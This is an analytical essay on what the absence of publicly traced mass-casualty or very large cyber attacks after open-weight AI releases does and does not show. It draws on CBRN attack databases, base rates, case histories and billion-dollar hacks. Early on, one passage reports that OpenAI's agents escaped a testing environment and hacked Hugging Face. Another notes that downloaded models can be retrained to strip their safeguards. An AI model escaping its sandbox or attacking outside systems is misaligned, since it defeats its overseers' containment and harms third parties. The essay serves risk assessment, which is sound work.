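# What the absence of mass-casualty attacks after open-weight AI releases does and does not show

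## What is the quiet after open-weight releases supposed to show?

Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack or a very large cyber attack to an open-weight AI model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or "weights" (the billions of numbers that training produces), and run the model outside the developer's view. Companies have released capable models this way for several years, despite warnings that someone would use one to make a biological or chemical weapon or to carry out a ruinous cyber attack. Here, a mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attack that causes at least 10 deaths or 100 injuries, and a very large cyber attack is one that causes at least 1 billion dollars in losses or stops essential services on a national scale. How much should the lack of any publicly traced attack change estimates of the risk?

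As of December 2026 the observation still seems to hold, though the evidence is indirect. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. It was published in mid-October, so presumably no such attack had occurred by then. In November, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quoted Sella Nevo, who directs an AI security centre at the research organisation RAND, as not knowing "which actor will try to exploit" AI's capabilities in biology first. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a round-up of biosecurity news from 21 November, lists the death of a nerve-agent developer and new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, but no AI-enabled attack.

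None of these people searched case files for traces of a model. The word "publicly" also matters, because an attack that killed ten people would make the news, but the attacker's choice of software might not. The same round-up includes a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that "we are still not fully ready to determine responsibility for the next biological attack".

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site distributes open-weight models, as Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* recounts. This was the year's most notorious AI security incident, but it is not a counterexample, because OpenAI had not published the weights of the models involved. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The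 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can keep logs, refuse requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up these controls, because people can copy the model and every copy keeps working whatever the developer later decides. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled". People who download a model can also undo its safeguards. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that if a company trains its model not to hack, anyone who downloads it can train it to hack again.

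So released models accumulate. The model of January 2025 is still in circulation alongside the model of last summer, and an attack next spring could involve either. The developer also can't monitor use the way the seller of a closed model can. When someone runs the weights at home, there is "no API, no logging, no telemetry", as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes it, though this may not always hold when a cloud company hosts the model. The developer of a closed model can at least check for dangerous customers before reporting that it has none.

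Some people who can download a model can't afford to run it, though. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert roughly guesses that serving a model on the scale of Claude Mythos, the closed system Anthropic had just announced, might take on the order of a hundred high-end chips and 10,000 dollars a day. That would exclude most of the people who could download it. Lambert asks readers not to treat the numbers as ground truth. The cost barrier also doesn't last long. The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

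### How far behind, and for how long

Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, for example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that month, scored 158.2.

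Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what is measured. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills alone in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Lambert, who cares more about reliability across varied work than about benchmark scores, puts the lag at 6 to 18 months.

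A near-frontier release is an open-weight model published within about a year of the best closed models of similar ability. The observation window is the calendar time after such a release during which people look for harm. The table lists selected releases and the length of each window up to 1 December 2026. Dates and scores up to April 2026 are from Epoch AI, except for the original R1. Its date is that of the "DeepSeek moment", which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) places in January 2025. The date for GLM-5.2 is from UK AISI, and the date for Kimi K3 is from the investor Tunguz. For GLM-5.3, the table uses a day when Cloutier and colleagues were already writing about it.

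| Release | Open-weight model | Developer | ECI score | Months to 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | – | about 22 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | DeepSeek | 142.2 | 18 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba | 145.8 | 16 |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 140.8 | 16 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 | 12 |
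| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148.2 | 10 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.6 | 7 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | – | 5 to 6 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | – | 4 to 5 |
| by 21 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | – | at least 3 |

The length of the quiet period depends on which release is counted as the first dangerous one. Someone who thinks R1 was already dangerous has to explain nearly two years without a mass-casualty attack. Cloutier and colleagues say that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agentic tasks that made closed models a large business. If models become useful to attackers at about the same time as they become useful to everyone else, which they may not, the relevant period is less than six months.

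Evidence about biology suggests the same thing. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described its closed GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Kimi K2.6, an open model released four months later, still scored about two points lower on the ECI. The comparison is rough, because the margins of error overlap and the ECI measures general ability, but it suggests that mid-2026 is about the earliest that open models could have reached the level that worried OpenAI.

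Open-weight models may not yet have reached the level of cyber capability that people fear most. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed. It found the open-weight GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models from before that jump. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the summer, in *AI #179 Part 2*, that Mythos-level ability would probably reach open models within a year. A lack of attacks before then can't count against warnings about what open models with that ability could do.

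### Three readings of the quiet

People can take the absence of attacks as reassurance, as no evidence because such attacks are rare, or as a puzzle because smaller signs of trouble ought to have come first. All three readings are familiar from the 2026 debate over open weights, though it is hard to find people who state them outright.

The reassuring argument is that people predicted disasters, companies released the models anyway, and the disasters didn't happen, so the danger was smaller than claimed. This argument is mostly implied. Lambert comes closest to making it when he recalls the alarm over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 and writes, "Both of these waves came and went." But he is describing waves of fear, not attacks, and he treats cyber risk as a harder case than the earlier scares because the weakness of real infrastructure is "far more tangible" than the mostly hypothetical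 biological risk of the GPT-4 period.

Others reach a reassuring conclusion for different reasons. In July 2026, the programmer who blogs as antirez called open weights the mildest of AI's risks and said that open models are not yet dangerous in fields like biology. He argued that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a frontier company, and that open models come out only after testing and after similar closed models have been in use for a while. The 235 companies that signed the 24 July open letter in favour of open weights say that closed models are "not inherently safe" because outsiders can't see them fail (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

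*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a May 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, argues from what has happened so far. It finds "limited evidence" that generative AI significantly improves what terrorists can do, and says that many of the feared threats "remain hypothetical". However, these findings cover chatbots of every kind, and the article does not assess open-weight models separately.

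People do make this argument, at least according to its targets. Mowshowitz complains that people constantly call on "doomers" to change their minds because everyone is not dead yet. He also concedes that the level of ability at which open models become unsafe "has proven higher than I expected", though he doesn't say what changed his mind. Still, this is a more defensible use of the quiet than the sweeping argument, since it treats the uneventful years as information about where the danger starts and leaves open whether there is any.

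The absence of mass-casualty attacks is also stronger evidence against forecasts that gave dates. *Propaganda or Science*, an older and very sceptical post about open models and bioterrorism, quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that biological risks from models without safeguards might become real "in the next two to three years". That period has passed, but Anthropic wrote "may" and was describing what models would make possible, so a 2026 without such attacks weakens the forecast without refuting it.

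A base rate is how often a kind of event happened per year before the change under study. If a river floods once in fifty years and somebody removes part of the levee, two dry years are very little evidence of whether that was wise. Mass-casualty biological attacks have a very low base rate, so we would expect a year or two without one even if open models had made them more likely.

Alexander states this most sharply, as the strongest objection to his own view. He writes that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that "there might not be ..." between AI doubling the effectiveness of an attack and multiplying it a thousandfold. But he thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks both more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking alone would get the public's attention.

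Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, describes the statistical problem in Transformer. For cyber there is a "huge sample size" of successful and failed attacks. For biology there are "less than a couple dozen throughout all of history", too few to tell whether lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Her contrast also limits the rarity reading, which fits biological weapons much better than it fits hacking in general. (Very large cyber attacks are a narrower class than hacking, and need their own count.)

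Predictions of enormous harm can be consistent with a long period without a mass-casualty attack. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open models that significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year "in expectation", with a lot of uncertainty. That figure is an average over possible futures. A one-in-ten chance each year of an attack that kills a million people would produce the same average, and about nine years in ten would pass without such an attack.

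The low base rate also gives some support to the less worried side. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of these people attack anybody. Perhaps few people want to. If so, a model that supplies skill changes less than one might fear, because it would provide little uplift on the factor that limits attacks. Uplift is the added chance of success that a model gives an attacker over other available help, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. *Propaganda or Science* breaks the idea into two useful questions: whether the attacker could easily have got the same information elsewhere, and whether the real obstacle was missing information or a lack of materials, equipment or practice.

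**Missing precursors.** Precursors are the more common events that precede an attack, such as inquiries, purchases, plots and failed attempts. People who take this view accept that mass-casualty attacks are too rare to learn from, so they look at precursors instead. They argue that if open models were giving attackers real help, there should by now be more bungled attempts and small attacks, even with no large one.

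Alexander and Mowshowitz both expect that smaller AI-assisted disasters will probably come before larger ones. "Before AI makes bioterrorism 1000x more effective, it will make it 2x more effective," Alexander writes, and he gives the example of an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. Mowshowitz expects that, if the onset is not too sudden, "we would probably first see smaller disasters happen via human intentional misuse". Neither says that the small disasters are overdue, or that their absence shows the danger to be low. Alexander thinks a small disaster will probably come first and governments will react to it, so he sees no need to spend goodwill on fighting open weights before then. One could argue from these predictions that we should have seen small disasters by now, but that argument also assumes that someone would have noticed them, which neither writer claims.

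That premise is weaker for some precursors than for others. A supplier can see a purchase and the police can find a laboratory, but nobody else sees a question that an attacker types into a model running on their own computer. Counts can also leave out plots that were discovered. Alexander is reassured by Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, where the median death toll of attacks by non-state groups is zero, but notes that the list omits people caught before releasing anything.

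## How often have mass-casualty biological and chemical attacks happened?

Almost nobody outside governments has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack. One public list of chemical and biological events includes only one since 1970 that killed at least 10 people or injured at least 100, and it caused no deaths. The list includes eight chemical attacks of that size, about one every six years. These counts exclude attacks by governments because the worry about open-weight models is mostly about people who don't have a government's laboratories. Governments have carried out far deadlier attacks, such as the Iraqi military's 1988 chemical attack on Halabja, which killed about 5,000 people.

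Both rates are rough, because people who compile lists of these attacks disagree about which cases to include, and a few doubtful cases can change the rates a lot.

### Two databases with different rules

The Global Terrorism Database is an open record of terrorist attacks around the world. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) searched it for attacks between 1970 and 2018 that used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) means. After excluding ambiguous cases and those that only partly met the database's definition of terrorism, it counted 390 incidents. Of these, 347 were chemical and killed 921 people, 31 were biological and killed nine, and 12 were radiological and killed nobody. The 390 incidents made up less than 0.3 percent of terrorist attacks.

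Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, describes a separate database at the University of Maryland. It holds 593 events from 1990 to June 2024, including plots that the plotters abandoned or the police stopped. Only 284 of the events were attacks or attempted attacks, of which about 237 were chemical and 28 biological. At least 546 people died from the agents used.

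The Maryland team's total is larger mostly because it includes people who pursued a weapon, while Tin and colleagues count only those who used one.

The datasets also differ in how they handle insurgents. At least 122 of Maryland's 284 attacks, or 43 percent, happened during an active insurgency, and Binder complains that researchers have confused insurgents with terrorists for decades. The Global Terrorism Database has a criterion that an act must fall outside legitimate warfare, which may exclude some battlefield attacks. But it does include some attacks by insurgents, since Tin and colleagues attribute 40 of the chemical attacks in their study to the Taliban.

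Ordinary criminals are mostly missing from both databases. Someone who poisons a crowd to ruin a business rival usually goes uncounted because the motive isn't ideological. Binder's team started a separate database of criminal cases to see what this leaves out. It has only 71 events, mainly from 2014 to 2023, but they caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. That is more than half the number of injuries in the main database, which covers 35 years of ideological attacks.

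Other compilers have reached very different totals. Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, assembled 450 CBRN incidents between 1950 and 2005 from news reports, existing literature and a restricted database. Two of the general terrorism databases they consulted had 67 and 41 such incidents.

Excluding some attacks can change the death toll even more than it changes the number of incidents. According to *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015*, nerve gas incidents killed 224 people on average. None of the nerve gas attacks by non-state groups described below killed more than about a dozen. The most likely explanation is that the average includes at least one attack that other researchers blame on a government, such as the one near Damascus in August 2013, which killed more than 1,400 people.

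The database also depends on what gets reported, because Binder's team works only from public sources. The United States accounts for 21 percent of its events and 35 percent of its identified attackers, and Binder thinks American attackers are overrepresented mainly because American courts publish more. Of China's 24 events, 22 are from 1998, when the government reported a series by one group. Cases surface late often enough that the team searches back to January 2000 for ones it missed.

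The Maryland data include about 456 events involving a chemical agent, roughly half of which got as far as an attack or an attempt. About 132 events involved a biological agent, and only around a fifth of those got that far. (Some plotters considered both, so the groups overlap.) Since 2011, every recorded biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing and can't spread from person to person.

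Neither database extends to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, so they can supply a rate only for the years before capable open-weight models. The years just before the release had unusually few incidents. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues) found that chemical incidents in the Global Terrorism Database peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. In the Maryland data, the last year with more than ten events of any kind was 2017, and every attack since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. The long-run average is therefore probably too high to use as the expected rate for 2025.

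### Counting only the large attacks

Neither Binder nor Tin and colleagues report how many attacks reached the mass-casualty threshold. They can be counted from Wm. Robert Johnston's list of chemical and biological events, which gives casualties for each entry and runs to December 2017. The list is one person's work, and he marks several entries as uncertain.

Eight chemical attacks by non-state groups or individuals on Johnston's list pass the threshold:

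- the poisoning of police officers in Zamboanga City in the Philippines in 1987
- an attack on the Turkish village of Ormancik in January 1994
- the sarin attack in Matsumoto, Japan, in June 1994
- the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995
- the poisoning of a school in Changde, China, in 2002
- the poisoning of a police base in Numaniyah, Iraq, in 2006
- an Islamic State attack on the Iraqi town of Taza in March 2016
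- a sulphur fire that the Islamic State started near Mosul in October 2016

The one biological attack was the 1984 salmonella poisoning in The Dalles, Oregon. Each rate in the table is the count divided by the number of years covered. The rates fall quickly as the threshold rises.

| What counts | Source and period | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack of any size | Tin and colleagues, 1970–2018 | 347 (7.1 a year) | 31 (0.6 a year) |
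| Attack or attempt of any size | Binder, 1990–June 2024 | about 237 (6.9 a year) | 28 (0.8 a year) |
| At least 10 deaths or 100 injuries | Johnston, 1970–2017 | 8 (one in 6 years) | 1 (one in 48 years) |
| At least 500 injuries | Johnston, 1970–2017 | 4 (one in 12 years) | 1 (one in 48 years) |
| At least 10 deaths | Johnston, 1970–2017 | 3 (one in 16 years) | 0 |
| At least 1,000 injuries | Johnston, 1970–2017 | 2 (one in 24 years) | 0 |
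| At least 100 deaths | Johnston, 1970–2017 | 0 | 0 |

Attacks that killed at least one person fall between the second and third rows. Binder counts 65 of them but gives their share as 31.3 percent, which would be 89 of the 284 attacks. That is roughly two or two and a half a year across all CBRN weapons.

The zeros in the last row depend on leaving out Jonestown. In 1978, 913 members of the People's Temple cult died in Guyana, most of them by poison. Johnston calls it a mass suicide. But 276 of the dead were children, so one could reasonably call much of it murder. Counted that way, it would be the deadliest chemical attack by a non-state group on the list.

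The count of eight is debatable too. Johnston marks the Numaniyah poisoning as unconfirmed, the Changde poisoning was an ordinary crime, and setting fire to a sulphur mine may not count as a chemical attack. Without these three, the rate drops to about one every ten years. Johnston also groups some attacks into series, so the list doesn't show which individual attacks were large. Four series had enough casualties in total, but the average attack in each was below the threshold. They are the chlorine bombings in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, two waves of suspected gas and water poisonings at Afghan girls' schools, and a run of food poisonings aimed mostly at Afghan police. If each series contained one attack above the threshold, the rate would rise to one every four years. The school cases are especially uncertain, because Johnston puts a question mark after the poison and some of them may have been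 mass panic.

Counting crimes would raise the rate further. Binder's team identified 12 individuals, all with criminal motives, who each killed five or more people with CBRN agents. They killed 203 people in all, an average of 17 each, so some of them must have killed more than 10. Johnston labels only one attack on his list as criminal, so the list probably misses most of these cases.

The biological count is more certain. Tin and colleagues found only nine deaths from biological attacks in 49 years, so no single attack in their data can have killed ten people. They also found 806 injuries. If those include the 751 people Johnston counts in The Dalles, all other biological attacks combined injured only 55 people, too few for a second attack above the injury threshold.

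A rate based on a single event is very uncertain. If attacks happen independently and at a constant average rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for one event in 48 years runs from one in 9 years to one in about 1,900 years. For the eight chemical attacks, it runs from one in 3 years to one in 14 years.

Chemical attacks don't happen independently, though. One cult carried out both Japanese attacks, and the Islamic State was behind both 2016 attacks, so the eight attacks come from at most six perpetrators. Long gaps are also normal in this record. More than seven years passed between the Tokyo attack and the next entry above the threshold, and between 2006 and 2016 more than nine years passed without a large attack outside the grouped series.

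Some researchers estimate how often attacks much larger than any on the list would happen by extrapolating from terrorism in general. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 10,878 attacks since 1968 that killed or injured someone and found that their frequency follows a power law. The number of attacks with at least *x* deaths is proportional to *x* to the power −(α − 1), and they estimated α at 2.38 for attacks with 12 or more deaths. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore makes attacks about 24 times rarer. If chemical attacks follow the same curve and those with at least 10 deaths happen once every 16 years, those with at least 100 deaths would happen about once every 380 years.

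Chemical attacks may not become rarer with size as quickly as that curve predicts. The estimate by Clauset and colleagues implies that attacks become about 29 times rarer when the minimum number of injuries rises tenfold. Johnston's list has seven chemical attacks with at least 100 injuries and two with at least 1,000, so the larger attacks are only 3.5 times rarer. This is weak evidence, because the counts are tiny and the list probably misses smaller attacks more often than large ones. But it agrees with an earlier analysis by Mohtadi, who found that the more casualties an attack causes, the more likely it is to involve CBRN weapons. If so, CBRN attacks account for a larger share of the expected casualties than of the number of attacks.

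Extrapolating from past attacks has also failed before. Mohtadi and Murshid (2007) expected another attack on the scale of the Tokyo subway attack by 2009 if recent trends continued, and found that the expected interval between such attacks was shrinking every year. Johnston's list contains no further attack on that scale through 2017, and the number of ideologically motivated events in the Maryland database has generally declined since about 2000.

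### Four cases, and when people understood them

In September 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in rural Oregon, contaminated food in several restaurants in The Dalles with salmonella. They made 751 people ill as a trial run for interfering in a coming election. This is the only biological attack since 1970 above the mass-casualty threshold. Health officials who investigated the outbreak at the time did not conclude that anyone had caused it deliberately, and it looked like the result of poor kitchen hygiene. They recognized it as an attack only in the autumn of 1985, when Rajneesh publicly accused some of his former aides and investigators found the same strain in the commune's laboratory.

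The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it tried both biological and chemical weapons. In the summer of 1993 its members released anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities learned what the cult had been doing only after they arrested its members in 1995. In June 1994 the cult released the nerve agent sarin at night in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring 270. Police identified the chemical within about a week, but they suspected a local resident.

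Investigators connected the Matsumoto attack to Aum only after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. They identified the chemical used in Tokyo as sarin within hours. Johnston gives 12 dead and 5,511 injured, while NPR Illinois (2013) gives 13 and 6,000, so the casualty count is not entirely settled even for such a well-known attack.

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill, which is below the threshold used here, even though this is probably the best-known biological attack. Doctors diagnosed the first case in early October, about two weeks after the first letters went out. Officials initially thought the infection might be natural, but more cases soon ruled that out. The Justice Department named Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an army laboratory, as the culprit in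 August 2008, shortly after he had killed himself, but Johnston's list still has a question mark after his name.

The Islamic State's chemical programme produced the last big surge of attacks in the Maryland database, from 2014 to 2017. Johnston lists chlorine attacks on soldiers in Iraq that injured 40 people in the autumn of 2014 and about 30 in January 2015. The attack on Taza with a blistering agent in March 2016 killed a three-year-old child and injured 600 people. The sulphur fire near Mosul that October killed two and injured 1,500. Victims of such attacks generally know straight away that something is wrong, but officials can still take a long time to establish who was responsible. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons took a year to conclude that the Islamic State had used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea in August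 2015.

Chemical attacks tend to hurt people within minutes or hours, in one place, so any delay is usually in identifying the attacker. A biological attack can be mistaken for an ordinary outbreak, in which case nobody looks for an attacker. The recent absence of known attacks is therefore better evidence about chemical weapons than about biological ones. If detection took as long as it did in The Dalles, an attack from early 2026 could still be recorded as food poisoning. A small or failed release, like Aum's anthrax, might never be discovered unless police arrested the perpetrators for another crime.

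### Why there have been so few

People who study these weapons give three main explanations for why attacks are rare: few people want to use the weapons, few are able to, or those who want to kill have easier options. All three may be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if an AI model made the missing skill easy to acquire.

Most people with the training to do harm never try. Even groups that want mass casualties may hold back, because most of them also want to survive. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* notes that a group with apocalyptic goals may still decline to use biological or chemical weapons if it cares about its own future. If lack of motive is the main limit, easier access to the skills should lead to only a few more attacks, from the small number of people who already want to carry them out.

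However, motive is hard to observe separately from skill. Someone who briefly considers a biological attack, decides it is impossible and forgets about it leaves no more trace than someone who never considered one. If a model made an attack look feasible, some of the people who had dismissed the idea might turn out to have had a motive all along.

How much we can infer about motive from the lack of attacks also depends on how many people could carry one out today, and experts disagree about that. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two estimates, from interviews with biosecurity professionals, of how many people in American universities could misuse published viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000, and Michael Montague, who works at two biology research organisations, estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard one laboratory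 step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody working at night. If Sharkey is right, thousands of capable people have all chosen not to attack, and lack of motive looks like a strong barrier. But if only a few dozen people are capable, as Montague estimated, the absence of attacks by them is almost no evidence of how a larger group would behave.

The record supports lack of skill as an explanation more strongly for biological weapons than for chemical ones. Binder finds that CBRN attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and limited to criminal insiders. Aum best illustrates the difference between the two kinds of weapon, since it failed with anthrax but killed people with sarin. The low share of biological plots that reach an attack is also consistent with a lack of skill, though the share would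 be low too if plotters lost interest.

Lack of skill looks like a weak explanation for the rarity of chemical attacks. Of the 12 individuals in Binder's data who killed five or more people, only one is known to have had an advanced education. People without much training can already carry out such attacks, yet few do, so something else must be keeping the number down.

If a lack of skill holds back biological attackers, then as skill becomes easier to acquire, more plots should reach an attempt, more attempts should cause casualties, and people with no scientific background should start to appear in cases that used to require an insider. There might also be more plots, because success would seem more likely.

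Terrorists who want to kill many people can use guns and bombs, which are easier to use than biological or chemical weapons. The Counter Extremism Project cites the attacks in Paris and Mumbai as proof that mass casualties don't require chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Olvera's interviewees add that biological weapons are bad for almost any practical purpose, since an attacker can't aim a virus, control its timing or easily protect his own side from it.

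Binder has some direct evidence that plotters switch from CBRN to conventional weapons. Of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. A British couple, for example, dropped a plan to use ricin in 2016 and turned to a bomb. Plotters can also switch back. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 moved from a chemical plan to a bomb on an aircraft, and when that failed it returned to a chemical plan, which the police stopped. Binder also suspects, but cannot show, that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first considered a CBRN one.

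On this account, an attacker's choice of weapon depends on how much a model helps with each one compared with the others. Olvera argues that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyber attacks easier, so it doesn't yet much change which one an attacker would choose. Easier access to skill would then lead to more violence of the familiar kinds, perhaps some more chemical attacks, and few or no additional biological ones until AI helped more with biology than with the other methods. People who look only at biological and chemical attacks could miss the increase, because most of it would be in bombings and hacking.

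## How often have very large cyber attacks happened?

Researchers have far more cyber attacks to count than biological or chemical attacks. The FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The average reported loss was about $19,000 per complaint. Attacks that cost at least $1 billion are much rarer and happen roughly twice every three years. Officials have linked very few deaths to hacking, and nobody has shown that any single cyber attack killed ten or more people.

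At least three very large cyber attacks have happened since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, including the largest theft of cryptocurrency on record. There is no public evidence that any of the attackers used an open-weight model.

### Seven attacks above a billion dollars

| Date | Attack | Estimated loss | Suspected attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | WannaCry, which locked computers around the world | $4–8 billion | North Korean state hackers |
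| June 2017 | NotPetya, which destroyed companies' data | about $10 billion | Russian military intelligence |
| February 2024 | Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company | $2.5 billion | BlackCat, a criminal gang |
| June 2024 | CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers | over $1 billion | BlackSuit, a criminal gang |
| February 2025 | Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange | $1.5 billion | North Korean state hackers |
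| August 2025 | Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker | $2.5 billion | Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose hacking collective |
| October 2026 | Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange | $6.3 billion | North Korean state hackers |

The two oldest estimates, for WannaCry and NotPetya, are the weakest. WannaCry hit 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to TechRepublic's *Top 15 cyber crimes*, and nobody added up the victims' losses. *Costly Cyber Fails in History* attributes the range of 4 to 8 billion dollars only to "some estimates", and the one precise cost it gives is about £92 million for Britain's National Health Service. The ten billion dollar figure for NotPetya is a White House estimate. The shipping company Maersk (DRJ, *The five costliest cyber attacks of all time*) and the manufacturers Reckitt Benckiser and Mondelez (Breached.company, *The 1.9 billion wake-up call*)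 reported losses of about 580 million dollars between them. Those losses make a worldwide total above a billion easy to believe, but ten billion involves a lot of extrapolation.

The later estimates measure different things. The Change Healthcare figure is the attack's cost to its parent company by the third quarter of 2024 (Breached.company), so it leaves out losses at hospitals and pharmacies. The CDK figure is an estimate for car dealers by the consulting firm Anderson Economic Group, cited in TechTarget's *15 of the biggest ransomware attacks in history*. For Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost to the whole economy, including more than 5,000 other organisations (Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). Its modelled range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025). *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive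 to date* (Hallam, 2025) converts the central estimate to about 2.5 billion dollars.

Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack* reports that Binance describes its 6.3 billion dollar figure as an estimate of the impact, not a confirmed amount stolen. The analytics firm Chainalysis put the theft at 5.9 billion. Binance and its partners have since frozen or intercepted about 2.85 billion, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), but the net loss is still far above the threshold.

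The last column also warrants some caution. WTOP News' *FBI accuses North Korean-backed hackers of stealing $1.5 billion in crypto* (2025) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft. The FBI also blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, but North Korea denies it, and President Trump said, "We don't know if it's North Korea," as quoted in Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026).

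Other cases could be added to the table. The 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax cost over 1.4 billion dollars, but DRJ includes legal settlements and fines in that sum. The theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit in 2023 affected thousands of organisations, but there is no reliable figure for its total cost. The table also leaves out attacks that qualify only because they stopped essential services on a national scale, such as the one that cut off about 24 million customers of the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar in December 2023.

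Expensive computer failures aren't always attacks. Anderson Economic Group estimates that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 cost about 7 billion dollars and a halt to American flights cost 1.9 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). Either would make the list if it had been deliberate, but CBS News doesn't attribute them to an attack.

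Dividing seven attacks by ten years would overstate the rate a little, because the starting year was chosen for its attacks. Counting from WannaCry but excluding it gives six attacks in nine and a half years, or 0.6 a year. The same calculation as for chemical attacks gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.4 a year. Including Equifax would raise the estimate to 0.7. Very large cyber attacks seem to cluster too, since the table has none between June 2017 and February 2024.

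The counts of biological and chemical attacks excluded attacks by governments. Doing the same here leaves three of the seven attacks, all carried out by criminals since February 2024. That is about one every three years over nearly ten years, and only the attack on Jaguar Land Rover came after R1.

Four of the attacks in the table happened in the eight years before R1's release and three in the 22 months after it. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more in 22 months would be about 7 percent, or 11 percent if the earlier count includes Equifax. This is at most weak evidence that very large attacks became more common after R1. The FBI attributes two of the three later attacks to the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, and a billion-dollar theft has become easier as exchanges hold more money. Binance alone held about 162.8 billion dollars in custody, according to The Korea Times'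 *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026).

### How much of the damage is in the tail

The billion-dollar threshold is about 200 times the cost of an average data breach. IT-Online's *AI is driving more breaches, at an average cost of $6m* (2026) reports that IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations puts that average at 4.99 million dollars. An average like this gives little information about rare, enormous losses.

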